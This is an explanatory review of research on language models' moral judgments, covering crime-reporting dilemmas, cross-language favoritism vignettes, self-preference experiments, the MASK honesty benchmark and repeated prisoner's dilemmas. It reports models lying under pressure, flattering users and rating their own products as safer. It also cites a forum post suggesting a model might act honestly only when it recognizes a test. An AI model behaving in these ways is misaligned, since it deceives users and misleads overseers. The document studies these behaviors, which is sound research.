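In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government published rules for automated driving. One rule forbids a car's software to distinguish between potential victims by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition, but allows programming that reduces the total number of injuries. The commission thus agreed with the Moral Machine's participants about saving more lives but rejected their preference for saving the young.

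The commission and the participants were different people, so the contrast alone doesn't show that anyone is inconsistent. The participants also had no way to say that age or status should not matter. Someone who thought an executive and a homeless man had an equal claim to life still had to choose which one to save, and a slight leaning repeated over millions of choices becomes a clear preference in the results.

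The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray tested this in 2020 by adding an option to treat both sides equally, and most people chose it when the sides differed in age, sex or status. Their participants were different from the Moral Machine's, but the result suggests that many people who favor the executive when forced to choose would reject a rule requiring cars to do so. A value learner trained only on the forced choices would adopt that rule.

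### A judgment is also an act

People often have an audience and a motive when they give a verdict. A manager who condemns nepotism in a survey looks fair and gives up nothing, but he could lose his sister's goodwill if he turns down his own nephew. Abeler and colleagues found that people want to look honest as well as be honest, and they may well want to look impartial too. An anonymous website reduces the pressure to look good to others, but people also like to think well of themselves.

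The way a question is asked can change the answer without changing anyone's values. Adding the word "should" removed most of Delphi's disagreements about human rights, and offering an extra option removed much of the favoritism in the car dilemmas. Haste may also matter, since a participant can click through 13 accidents without thinking long about any of them. But the evidence that haste increases favoritism is mixed, because Agan and colleagues' second experiment did not replicate the result of their first.

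The same problem affects the ratings that developers use to tune assistants. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. It later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. A user who gives a compliment a thumbs-up may not approve of flattery.

Showing people their own answers side by side could be one way to get closer to reflective approval. Someone who spared the executive in the car dilemma and then said that status should not matter could decide which answer to withdraw. This would take more time than collecting single verdicts, and some people would probably want to keep both answers.

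## What language models call right, expect of people and say they would do

Experimenters can ask a language model several questions about the same act in separate conversations and compare the answers. Recent experiments on reporting crimes suggest that a model's answers to "Is it right?" and "Do people do it?" often differ, which would not happen if the model approved of whatever it expected people to do.

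### One crime, three questions

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) used the whistleblower's dilemma, in which a witness to a crime must choose between reporting it and protecting the culprit. Each prompt described a crime and the culprit's relationship to the witness, then asked one of three questions: "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" or "Do you report it?" The model had to answer yes or no and give a reason.

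The crimes were assault, burglary and fraud, each at four levels of severity. The mildest fraud was padding a travel expense by $20, and one of the worst was padding a department's budget by $20,000. The culprit could be a stranger to the witness, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative.

The researchers combined four levels of severity with four of closeness. For each of the 16 combinations, they wrote 27 variants, using three types of crime, three descriptions of each type and three wordings of the relationship (a relative, for example, could be a parent, a sibling, or a son or daughter). They asked three questions about each of the 432 situations, for a total of 1,296 prompts.

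The six models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. They came out in 2024 and 2025, so newer models may answer differently.

For each combination, the researchers calculated the share of prompts to which a model answered yes. The median share was above 0.9 for every model when the question was whether reporting was right. Shares were much lower and varied widely, averaging about 0.5, when the question was whether people report. The models' answers about what they would do themselves were close to their answers about what is right, averaging above 0.9.

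All six models answered yes more often when the crime was worse and less often when the culprit was closer to the witness. But the relationship greatly affected whether they expected people to report the crime, and had very little effect on whether they called reporting right.

The yes-or-no format shows which way a model leans but not how well it estimates what people would do, so the average of 0.5 does not mean that the models predicted half of all witnesses would report. Suppose 60 percent of witnesses would report a stranger and 40 percent would report a brother. A model that estimated both figures correctly and answered according to the majority would always say yes for the stranger and no for the brother. Its shares of yes answers would be 1 and 0, a far larger gap than the actual 20 percentage points.

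### Fairness words and loyalty words

The models' explanations changed along with their answers. In one prompt, a witness's best friend breaks into a home and clears out the valuables. The model o3-mini answered that it was right to report the burglary but that people don't. Kim and colleagues matched the words in each explanation to a dictionary of moral terms and calculated the percentage in each category.

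| | Is it right to report it? | Do people report it? |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini's answer | Yes | No |
| Fairness words | 60 | 0 |
| Loyalty words | 0 | 67 |
| Care words | 20 | 0 |
| Authority words | 20 | 33 |

Across the models, explanations of what people do contained a higher proportion of loyalty words than explanations of what is right or what the model would do. Loyalty words also became more common as the culprit got closer to the witness, most steeply when the question was about what people do.

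The dictionary's categories are crude. "Theft" counts as a fairness word and "family" as a loyalty word, so an explanation can score on either just by repeating the facts. "Betrayal" is listed under fairness but "betraying" under loyalty. Some of the increase in loyalty words probably comes from models mentioning the relative in the prompt. But the crimes and relationships were the same for all three questions, so this is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the questions. The researchers also found similar patterns with a program that judges whole passages instead of counting words.

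A model's explanation also may not reveal what produced its answer. The word counts show that a model can describe the pull of loyalty when it predicts what people do, but they do not show that loyalty or fairness caused its verdict.

### Is the gap a fault?

Kim and colleagues consider the gap a problem. They think the models represent how relationships influence people but fall back on rigid rules when asked to decide. They warn that advice from such a model may seem detached from how people reason and act.

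What people do and what they should do are questions with different correct answers. A doctor can consistently think that many patients stop taking their antibiotics early and that they should finish them. If the models' verdicts had followed their predictions, the models would have approved of whatever they expected people to do, including acts that most people condemn. A value learner needs to distinguish what people typically do from what they approve of, and these models did.

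*Mind the Gap*, a workshop abstract that describes the same design of 1,296 scenarios, presents the gap between models' own stances and their predictions more favorably, as a way to study how models handle norms and social facts "rather than a flaw". People may have a similar gap, described in the title of a 2021 psychology paper, *What we would (but shouldn't) do for those we love*.

The verdicts are easier to criticize than the gap. Many people would hesitate to say that someone should report his mother for adding $20 to a travel claim, and not only because doing so would be hard for them. *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (2017) reports three studies in which participants rated a person who acted impartially as less moral than one who favored someone close. McManus and colleagues found much the same for everyday favors, though not when the helper's role required impartiality.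 If loyalty affects what people approve of as well as what they do, a model whose verdicts hardly depend on the relationship has learned a simplified version of human approval.

The wording of the question may make the models look stricter than they are. Someone who thinks a son may either report his mother or keep quiet can truthfully answer yes to "Is it right to report it?" A share above 0.9 therefore shows that the models call reporting right, but not that they call silence wrong. Asking whether keeping quiet would be wrong would show whether they give loyalty any weight.

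Kim and colleagues suggest that a model that consistently gives loyalty little weight may be coherent but culturally selective, because some traditions, including several in East and South Asia, give more moral weight to duties that come with a relationship or role. This criticism is about whose approval the model learned, so it would still apply if the model predicted conduct perfectly.

### Predicting what people approve

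Kim and colleagues treat the question "Is it right?" as a measure of the injunctive norm, which is what most people approve of, but it elicits the model's own verdict. A model could correctly predict that a woman's neighbors would forgive her for protecting her son and still answer that she should report him. To test whether the model can predict approval, an experimenter would have to ask it whether people think reporting him is right.

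*Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) asks models to predict how people would react to someone who breaks a norm and how people think others should react. The models did worse on the second task. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.69 on the first task and 0.62 on the second for people with close ties, and 0.56 and 0.46 for people with weaker ties. The paper concludes that models may be adequate rough guides to what people do but unreliable guides to the expectations behind it.

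That seems to conflict with the much stronger claim in the title of *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025). Both could be right. Individuals often misjudge what everyone else thinks, so a model could outperform most of them and still predict approval less accurately than conduct. Everyday norms may also be easier to predict than people's reactions when someone breaks them.

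People do not always agree on what is right, either. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues compared models' judgments with the spread of human judgments on 1,618 real dilemmas and found that the models matched people only when people largely agreed. Like Delphi's single verdicts, a model's near-constant yes may therefore sometimes hide disagreement among people.

### Whether tuning produces the gap

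Developers train assistants to give answers that people will approve of, so tuning is an obvious explanation for the models' strict verdicts. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) makes a similar general claim in its title. Sivaprasad and colleagues compared base and tuned Llama models and found that the tuned versions gave samples on the ideal side more often, which also supports this explanation.

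Kim and colleagues looked for an effect of training in four versions of OLMo, a family of open models. They compared two sizes, each with one version tuned to follow instructions and another tuned to reason at length before answering.

The average share of yes answers about what people do was 0.11 and 0.13 in two versions, and 0.75 and 0.78 in the other two. One version answered yes more often when asked whether people report crimes (0.75) than when asked whether it is right to report them (0.58). In all four, the model's answers about itself were closer to its answers about what is right than to its predictions about people.

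This is good evidence that the size of the gap depends on the model, but weak evidence that tuning causes the gap. The researchers left out base models because the test depends on following instructions consistently, which base models do poorly. Without a base model for comparison, the researchers could not tell how much of the strictness came from ordinary text.

### What "Do you report it?" measures

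Kim and colleagues call a language model's answer such as "yes, I report it" a behavioral intention, a term from a psychological theory of how attitudes and social expectations lead to action. The answer describes an action the model has not taken. People do not always do what they intend, and a model's stated intention likewise needs checking against what it does when it can act.

The model also has no family, and the prompts don't tell it to imagine that the culprit is its own relative. The culprit is the witness's parent or friend, and the final question then switches to "you". The model could reasonably answer as an outsider with no loyalty to the culprit. SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, describes a study of how people respond to a friend's wrongdoing. The researchers thought that third-person language had helped participants reason more objectively than first-person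 language. A fairer test would ask the model to imagine that its own brother had committed the burglary.

DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a usable answer to the "you" question only 82 percent of the time, compared with more than 99 percent for the other two questions. Kim and colleagues attribute unusable answers mainly to technical failures, but these would probably have affected all three questions about equally. Some of the unusable answers may instead have avoided saying that a piece of software would call the police.

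The human check is also limited. Four annotators judged 80 of the situations and all agreed on 61 percent of them. Agreement beyond chance was moderate, at 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The annotators' answers had an average rank correlation of 0.94 with the models' predictions of conduct. But according to the paper, the annotators decided whether each crime *should* be reported, which is a question about approval. The high correlation therefore does not show that the models predicted conduct accurately, and Kim and colleagues concede that they cannot assess this.

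If the annotators did answer the question about approval, the models may have a different weakness: being stricter than the annotators. The models' own verdicts on reporting were nearly always yes, while the annotators' approval varied across situations, in roughly the same order as the models' predictions of conduct. Four annotators are too few to establish that the models were stricter, particularly since the paper describes them in one place as hired and in another as members of the research team.

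### A relative for the job, in nine languages

A model may also judge the same act differently in different languages. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, reasoned that people who live with corrupt officials and unreliable courts write about bribes and tax evasion differently from people who can trust the state. If models absorb this difference from text, they should be more lenient about such acts in the languages of countries with weak institutions.

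He asked six models, in nine languages, to rate how acceptable a decision was on a scale from 1 to 5. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3. The languages were Danish, Japanese, English, Chinese, Swahili, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian and Bengali.

His main study used 15 situations involving bribes, political protest, whistleblowing, favoritism and taxes. Each had an explicit version, which was supposed to say directly that institutions were failing, and an ambiguous version that left this open. Nine other vignettes described private matters, such as lying to a friend to get out of a party.

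In one of the favoritism vignettes, a manager hires a relative with less experience and only the minimum qualifications over the other applicant, who has excellent qualifications and came first in the selection. In another, an official gives a contract to a friend's company although a competitor's bid is slightly cheaper and technically stronger. In the third, a school admits a family friend's child ahead of better-qualified applicants.

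For each vignette, Powdthavee averaged the ratings in each language and calculated the standard deviation of the nine averages. The smaller this number, the less the language mattered. The table gives it for the three favoritism vignettes and, for comparison, three others.

| Decision | Ambiguous version | Explicit version |
|---|---|---|
| Manager hires a relative | 0.040 | 0.158 |
| Official gives a contract to a friend's company | 0.047 | 0.045 |
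| School admits a friend's child | 0.156 | 0.043 |
| Driver pays a police officer to drop a false charge | 0.341 | 0.252 |
| Tradesperson underreports income | 0.227 | 0.342 |
| Business owner hides cash sales from the tax authority | 0.209 | 0.044 |

The hire and the contract had the two smallest values among the 15 ambiguous vignettes. Across both versions of every situation, favoritism vignettes still had four of the five smallest values. The fifth was for the explicit version of the vignette about hidden cash sales, so agreement across languages is not unique to favoritism.

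In the ambiguous version, each language's average came from 120 ratings, 20 from each model. If a model's repeated ratings of the same vignette had a standard deviation of 0.4 (an invented figure), chance alone would make the nine averages vary by about 0.037. The 0.040 for hiring a relative could therefore mean that language made no difference.

### Agreement about what?

A small difference between languages does not show whether the models approved of the hire. They could have condemned it in all nine languages, accepted it in all nine, or chosen the middle of the scale every time. The mean acceptability rating would settle this, but Powdthavee plots the mean ratings without identifying the vignettes and doesn't state the figures in the text.

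The nearest published figures come from his first study, which used only explicit wording. In English, the four models from Western companies gave all the situations involving institutions an average rating of 2.94, just below the midpoint of 3. But that average combines favoritism with bribes, protests and tax evasion, so it is weak evidence about the manager.

The rating scale could also hide differences. A model has to choose a whole number, so one that is slightly more lenient in Hindi than in Danish may still answer 2 in both.

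### Shared intuitions or shared training

Powdthavee suggests that moral intuitions about favoritism are more stable across cultures than those about bribes. He points out that family is a social institution rather than a state one, so people's views of it may depend less on whether courts and tax offices work.

If so, people's judgments should also agree, but Trompenaars's managers differed widely from country to country on whether a professional may bend the rules for a friend. The comparison is indirect, because Powdthavee used different vignettes and did not ask people to rate them. Still, it gives little reason to think that Danes and Bengalis would agree about the manager as closely as the models did in Danish and Bengali.

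Uniform tuning could also explain the agreement, since developers tune one model for use in every language. Powdthavee argues that such training makes models respond alike when a prompt plainly signals a moral issue. He uses this to explain why the differences between languages were smaller in the explicit versions of 12 of the 15 situations.

His ambiguous favoritism vignettes may contain the same kind of signal. All three include a statement that the choice could affect fairness, a word that does not appear in the ambiguous vignettes about bribes, protests or taxes. The explicit version of the hiring vignette replaces that statement with two details, that family loyalty matters where the manager lives and that the relative needs the job, and the difference between languages becomes almost four times as large. This would fit if mentioning fairness prompts a standard answer, while mentioning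 loyalty leaves more room for the language to affect the answer.

The other two favoritism vignettes don't follow this pattern. Language mattered equally little in both versions of the contract vignette, and in the school vignette it mattered more when the text mentioned fairness. The explicit versions also included a second, freer translation, which may have added variation of its own. Three vignettes are too few to explain these differences.

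The tuning explanation also fits poorly with the bribery vignette. Developers presumably discourage bribery at least as firmly as nepotism, yet responses to the driver who pays the police officer differed more between languages than responses to any other ambiguous vignette. Perhaps that case is harder to judge because the driver is innocent, while the manager who passes over the best candidate breaks a familiar workplace rule.

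The training text may matter as much as the tuning. Powdthavee notes that the models were trained mainly on English, and GPT-4o produced most of the translations from English originals. A model might apply much the same workplace ethics in every language because it learned them from the same English documents.

Other research suggests that models understate how much people differ. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports this for everyday norms. PsyPost describes a study in which models underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations even when prompted in local languages. These findings make shared training a more plausible explanation than shared human intuitions, though they do not show whether the text or the tuning is responsible.

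Powdthavee's broader theory also has only modest support. The difference between the ambiguous and explicit versions fell short of statistical significance. Ratings of the ambiguous vignettes varied more across languages than ratings of the private ones. But across all nine languages, the correlation between differences in ratings and differences in the quality of institutions was only 0.16, which could easily be chance. It rose to 0.52 when he excluded Chinese, but he decided to do this after seeing the data, and he labels the analysis exploratory.

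Asking people in each of the nine language communities to rate the same manager would show whether they agree as closely as the models do. Giving the vignette to base models as well as tuned ones, perhaps as a story to continue with a neighbor's opinion of the hire, would help show why the models agree. If the neighbor's opinion varied by language in the base models' stories but the tuned models' ratings did not, tuning would be the more likely cause. If the neighbor's opinion was also similar across languages, the training text would be the more likely cause, and the human ratings would show whether that text represents the people who speak each language.

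## Whether language models act on the norms they state

When a language model answers that a witness should report his brother, the answer has no consequences. To find out whether models act on such norms, experimenters have to give them tasks in which they could favor someone, lie or retaliate. Several groups have done this, but most did not also ask the same models what they approve of. Their results therefore show how the models behave, but less clearly whether that behavior breaks norms the models state.

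### A preference for its own name

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight widely used models. In the basic test, a model receives a list of 16 words, half pleasant ("love", "peace") and half unpleasant ("war", "agony"), and must write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each. The score is the share of words the model pairs in its own favor, which means pleasant words with its own name and unpleasant words with its rival's. A score of 0.5 means no preference.

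On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 0.87 and 0.98 against each rival. But through the developer interface, GPT-4o scored only 0.51 against Claude and 0.53 against Gemini. Apparently, the website adds a hidden instruction identifying the model as ChatGPT, and the developer interface does not.

The researchers then added one line in which they told each model, truthfully or falsely, who it was. They also repeated the test with the names of the companies that make the models.

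| Model and preference measured | True identity in the instructions | Rival's identity in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT over Gemini | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o: GPT over Claude | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Anthropic | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over GPT | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over Claude | 0.90 | 0.12 |
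| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over OpenAI | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.13 |

The preference thus followed the name in the instructions rather than the model's real maker. When the researchers told the models they were "Kingo", a product of the fictitious company Ramp AI, the models favored Kingo and Ramp AI.

Lehr and colleagues measure effects with Cohen's *d*, which divides a difference by how much the answers vary. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large. On the websites it ranged from 1.1 to 5.2, and under false identities it reached 37.5 in favor of the rival. The figures are high partly because a model that gives nearly the same answer 240 times leaves hardly any variation to divide by. The task also forces a choice between two names and forbids random answers, so a slight preference could decide all 16 words.

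Mentioning a name is not enough to explain the preference, because the instruction "You are not ChatGPT" often strengthened the preference for the other model. Role-playing is harder to rule out. Instructions to be neutral and unbiased left Gemini's preference unchanged and reduced GPT-4o's only slightly, but a model could be playing the role of a ChatGPT that considers itself unbiased. A better argument against role-playing is that both models also paired words such as "me" with pleasant words when the instructions gave them no identity.

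### Rating a candidate who praised the model

A strong word association need not affect decisions. Lehr and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4o associated men with male-dominated jobs but did not systematically favor men when selecting people for those jobs. They add that people may decline to hire an unqualified uncle even if they would like to. Lehr and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for advice on three decisions, without saying that the situations were invented.

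In one test, an executive wanted ratings of a candidate for marketing manager who had complimented one language model and dismissed another. When the instructions identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, it gave the candidate who praised GPT an average of 5.17 on a 7-point scale and the one who praised Gemini 4.98. When they identified it as Gemini, the candidate who praised Gemini averaged higher, at 5.12 to 5.05.

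The other decisions concerned a security software proposal and the safety of a medical chatbot, each powered by one model or its rival. The gap was largest for the chatbot. When told that it was Gemini, GPT-4o rated the safety of a Gemini-powered chatbot at 5.12 and that of a GPT-powered one at 4.57.

Across the three decisions, models rated the option that matched their assigned identity significantly higher in 20 of 24 comparisons. The only significant result in the other direction came when Gemini, correctly identified, rated a Claude-powered chatbot as safer than a Gemini-powered one. The ratings favored the matching option an estimated 65.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no preference.

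Most of the gaps were below a quarter of a point. The candidate's advantage of 0.18 points, averaged over four questions, amounts to one extra point on one question in about three of every four conversations, which is small but could decide a close competition.

Some of the favoritism may be innocent, because an executive who consults ChatGPT probably works at a company that uses it, where a candidate who likes ChatGPT might fit in better. This would not explain why a medical chatbot became safer when the adviser's name changed.

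Self-preference resembles in-group favoritism in that an arbitrary label is enough to produce it, as when people favored strangers who liked the same painter. It also extends to the company, the nearest thing a model has to a group, but less clearly to the company's chief executive. Even when correctly identified as GPT-4o, the model associated Google's Sundar Pichai with more pleasant words than OpenAI's Sam Altman. The resemblance to nepotism is weaker because much of people's approval of helping a cousin comes from a sense of obligation, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a model owes its maker anything.

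The main experiments show that the models failed to be neutral when told to be, which is a failure to follow an instruction. They don't show whether the models would also have condemned the favoritism, because the models were not asked whether an adviser should favor people who praise it.

### Separating lies from mistakes

GPT-4 gave zero as the ideal number of lies for a person to tell in a week, which is some evidence of a stated norm against lying. Testing whether a model acts on this norm requires distinguishing lies from honest mistakes, but most tests of "truthfulness" only check whether answers are correct.

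Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compare what a model says under pressure with what it believes. They establish its belief by asking about a fact several times without pressure and checking that the answers are consistent. They also record what it says when a prompt puts honesty in conflict with another goal. The model has lied if that statement differs from its belief. A model whose belief is false is inaccurate, but it can still be honest.

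If a model consistently answers that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent, which is correct, but then writes a press statement for a politician that puts the rate below 5 percent, it has lied. If it had believed the rate was below 5 percent, the same statement would have been an honest error. The researchers count refusals, evasive answers and cases without a consistent belief as neither lies nor honest statements.

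They tested 30 models on 1,500 such examples. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 percent of them, Grok 2 in 63 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent. None of the leading models they compared was openly honest in more than 46 percent. Another language model scored the responses, and its scores matched the researchers' own labels on 86.4 percent of a sample of 150.

Later results are better for some models. On Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public leaderboard based on 500 unpublished examples, the best score is now above 96 percent. The table gives the percentage of examples in which each of several models did not lie.

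| Model | Did not lie |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 95.3 |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 87.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental, March 2025) | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 44.5 |

For 2026 models, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a website's summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports 95.4 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3 for Opus 4.6 and 89.1 for Sonnet 4.6. The improvement has not been steady. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models because it more often followed some instructions to assert claims it knew to be false.

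### What a high honesty score leaves out

The percentage of answers that are not lies includes evasive ones. According to Scale Labs, roughly 25 to 35 percent of responses involve either evasion or a missing belief. If that holds for Claude Sonnet 4, the model was openly honest in only about 60 to 70 percent of the examples. *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers' online announcement, also counts a model as evasive if it misleads by leaving something out. A forum post, *smarter models lie less*, raises the possibility that a capable model could recognize the test and behave honestly only during it.

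The scores also don't estimate how often models lie in ordinary use. People wrote the prompts to make seven models fail, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models and their close relatives may therefore look unusually dishonest, and a newer model may look better partly because nobody designed the prompts to make it fail.

The lies in the test do not all reflect the same fault. In most categories, 15 to 25 percent of the prompts ask outright for a false position, and in the disinformation category about half do. A model that complies is deceiving readers on a client's behalf, which differs from the small self-serving lies people record in diaries. This compliance most likely comes from training to follow instructions.

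Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). They attribute differences in honesty mainly to design decisions and fine-tuning. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of an independent replication, supports this view. Most of the seven newer models it covers followed the earlier trend, but two were much more honest than it would predict.

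### One defection in ten rounds

The best-known evidence of retaliation comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect, but a player earns most by defecting while the other cooperates. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the rest, and GPT-4 never cooperated again after that first defection.

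A player who cared only about points would do the same, so this isn't necessarily a grudge. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and a lone defector earns 5. Since the program cooperated from the second round on whatever GPT-4 did, GPT-4 would earn 5 points a round by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what the program would do, GPT-4 defected from the first round, before it had anything to retaliate for.

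Concern for points cannot be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began cooperating again in the third round, even though the payoffs had not changed. People also forgive more readily when harm may have been accidental. But the added sentence might just have hinted at the answer the experimenters wanted.

The refusal to cooperate persisted when the researchers changed the order of the options, their labels and the units of payment. But they set the temperature to zero, so repeating the same game would have added little information.

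*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) also found that GPT-4 rarely returned to cooperation after both players had defected. In the same experiments, two players told to care about fairness cooperated nearly 100 percent of the time, while two told to be selfish did so less than 10 percent of the time. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 were more accommodating, and in *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) they cooperated more than people usually do.

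More recent work suggests that models partly play the game they have read about instead of the one they are given. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) reversed the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o's first-round defection rate rose from zero to 35 percent when it reasoned first and to 70 percent when it did not. It partly adjusted to the change, but its written reasoning still described parts of the standard game, in which a lone defector goes free. Mistral-Nemo, a smaller model, hardly changed its play. Explanations from both models also mentioned tit for tat, the textbook strategy of copying the other player's last move. If a model retaliates because it has learned this strategy from game theory, it has not necessarily learned anything about revenge.

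GPT-4 is now an old model, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. No published study appears to have repeated the single-defection test on models released in 2026, so this evidence does not show whether current systems would resume cooperation. The experiments also do not report whether GPT-4 stated that forgiving was right.

### Questionnaire values and chosen actions

Two larger projects measured the values models state and what they then choose or write. Both used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes benevolence, security, tradition, achievement and power.

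Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, built a dataset called VALACT-15K from 3,000 scenarios in which Reddit users asked for advice. For each scenario, two language models wrote possible actions that expressed different values, and the researchers arranged these into five four-option questions. Ten models answered the questions and also completed a standard questionnaire, which asks how closely the respondent resembles people with various values. The researchers also gave the questionnaire and a sample of the scenarios to 55 Americans and kept the answers of the 47 who passed attention checks.

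Across the ten values, the correlation between a value's importance in the questionnaire and how often the corresponding actions were chosen was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Huang and colleagues call this a "knowledge-action gap". Both figures are very uncertain because there are only ten values. If we treat the values as a random sample, a correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. The result gives no reason to think that models are less consistent than people.

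The mismatch is unlikely to come from ignorance of the values. When asked to pick the action that best fitted a named value, four models were right 88.7 percent of the time on average. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who held that value.

A more plausible cause is that the two tests measure different things. Someone who cares deeply about tradition may still reject the traditional option when the question is how to pay off a credit card. The average person's choices in the scenarios correlated at 0.99 with the models' choices, which suggests that some options were better advice.

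The models were also nearly identical to one another in the scenarios, with correlations of at least 0.99 for every pair, whereas correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this contrast comes from the amount of data, since most of the models answered all 15,000 questions in five wordings, while each person answered a little over 100. People also gave the same answer only 69.4 percent of the time when a question was repeated with its options in a different order. Still, noise alone is unlikely to explain such a wide range, and a model that matches the average person will misrepresent many individuals.

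Choosing an option from a list also shows what a model would recommend, which may differ from what it would do. Similarly, the answers about reporting a crime showed only what the model said it would do.

### Whether reasoning first closes the gap

If models depart from their stated values because they reply without reasoning first, reasoning should bring their replies closer to those values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested this on 4,941 dilemmas. It used VALDI, a method for comparing a model's stated values with the advice it writes.

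For each dilemma, the model first stated whether advice to the user should encourage, discourage or be neutral toward each of the ten values. In separate tasks, it replied to the user either immediately or after four steps of reasoning. Another model then identified which values each reply encouraged or discouraged. The table gives the agreement between stated values and replies on about 500 of the dilemmas, where 1 is perfect agreement.

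| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning lowered agreement in three models and raised it in Gemini 3 Flash. All four differences were statistically significant but small. Rakshit and colleagues also measured distance in steps, where moving from "encourage" to "neutral" is one step. On the full set of dilemmas, GPT-4o's immediate replies were about 3.4 steps from its stated values, out of a possible 20, and its replies after reasoning were about 3.6 steps away, or roughly one more step for every five dilemmas.

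Much of the disagreement may come from values that the replies don't mention. The method treats these values as neutral, so a model that says advice should encourage benevolence, security and self-direction loses marks if its reply deals only with security, even though a sensible adviser also leaves things out. The model that scored the replies also made errors. Its agreement with human annotators, corrected for chance, was about 0.62, and such errors would make even a perfectly consistent model look inconsistent.

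GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement and stimulation while reasoning but took no stand on them in its reply, whereas security and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) carried over into the reply more often. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that tuning teaches models to favor socially acceptable values in their final answers, but they did not test this by comparing models before and after tuning.

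They also tested a repair in which a second system compared GPT-4o's reply with its stated values and rewrote the reply where the two differed. This raised agreement from 0.451 to 0.577 after two rounds, while revising only the reasoning barely helped. Some improvement was almost guaranteed because the same method guided the rewriting and scored it. But human judges who did not know which reply was which also preferred the rewritten ones in about two-thirds of the comparisons they could decide.

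Reasoning had similarly mixed effects on the honesty scores. On the leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided lying in 72.3 percent of examples without extended reasoning and 82.1 percent with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 49 percent with or without it, and o3-mini did no better at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest. Whether reasoning helps seems to depend on how the developer trained the model to use it.

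### Text, tuning or the task

A model might favor itself, lie or refuse to forgive because it learned the habit from human writing, because of tuning, or because of how the experiment was set up. The experiments described here are best at detecting the third cause. Rewording a prompt, adding a neutral option or changing the payoffs should remove behavior that the setup produced, but not a real tendency. Self-preference persisted through several such changes, while GPT-4o's play in the prisoner's dilemma was less consistent.

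Another check is to give people the same test. In VALACT-15K, people showed the same mismatch as the models. The models may have copied a human inconsistency, or the two halves of the test may not be comparable for anyone. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by measuring the same value in the same situation in both halves, for example by asking respondents whether one should tell a client about an error and then having them write to the client.

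Lehr and colleagues found that models pair "me" with pleasant words. The models may have copied this preference from people, who tend to write well of themselves, but tuning would explain it equally well, because developers train assistants to describe themselves as helpful. Testing a base model would again help to separate the two explanations. If it continued the word list in the same way, the training text would be the more likely source. Researchers could then remove flattering first-person sentences from that text, as Hu and colleagues did with partisan posts, and see whether the preference shrank.

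Comparing many finished models, as Ren and colleagues did, cannot show why models lie under pressure, because larger models differ from smaller ones in tuning as well as size. A better test would give several copies of one base model different amounts of training to obey instructions. If the copies with more of this training lied more under pressure, most of the lies would be a side effect of making the model useful to whoever writes the prompt.

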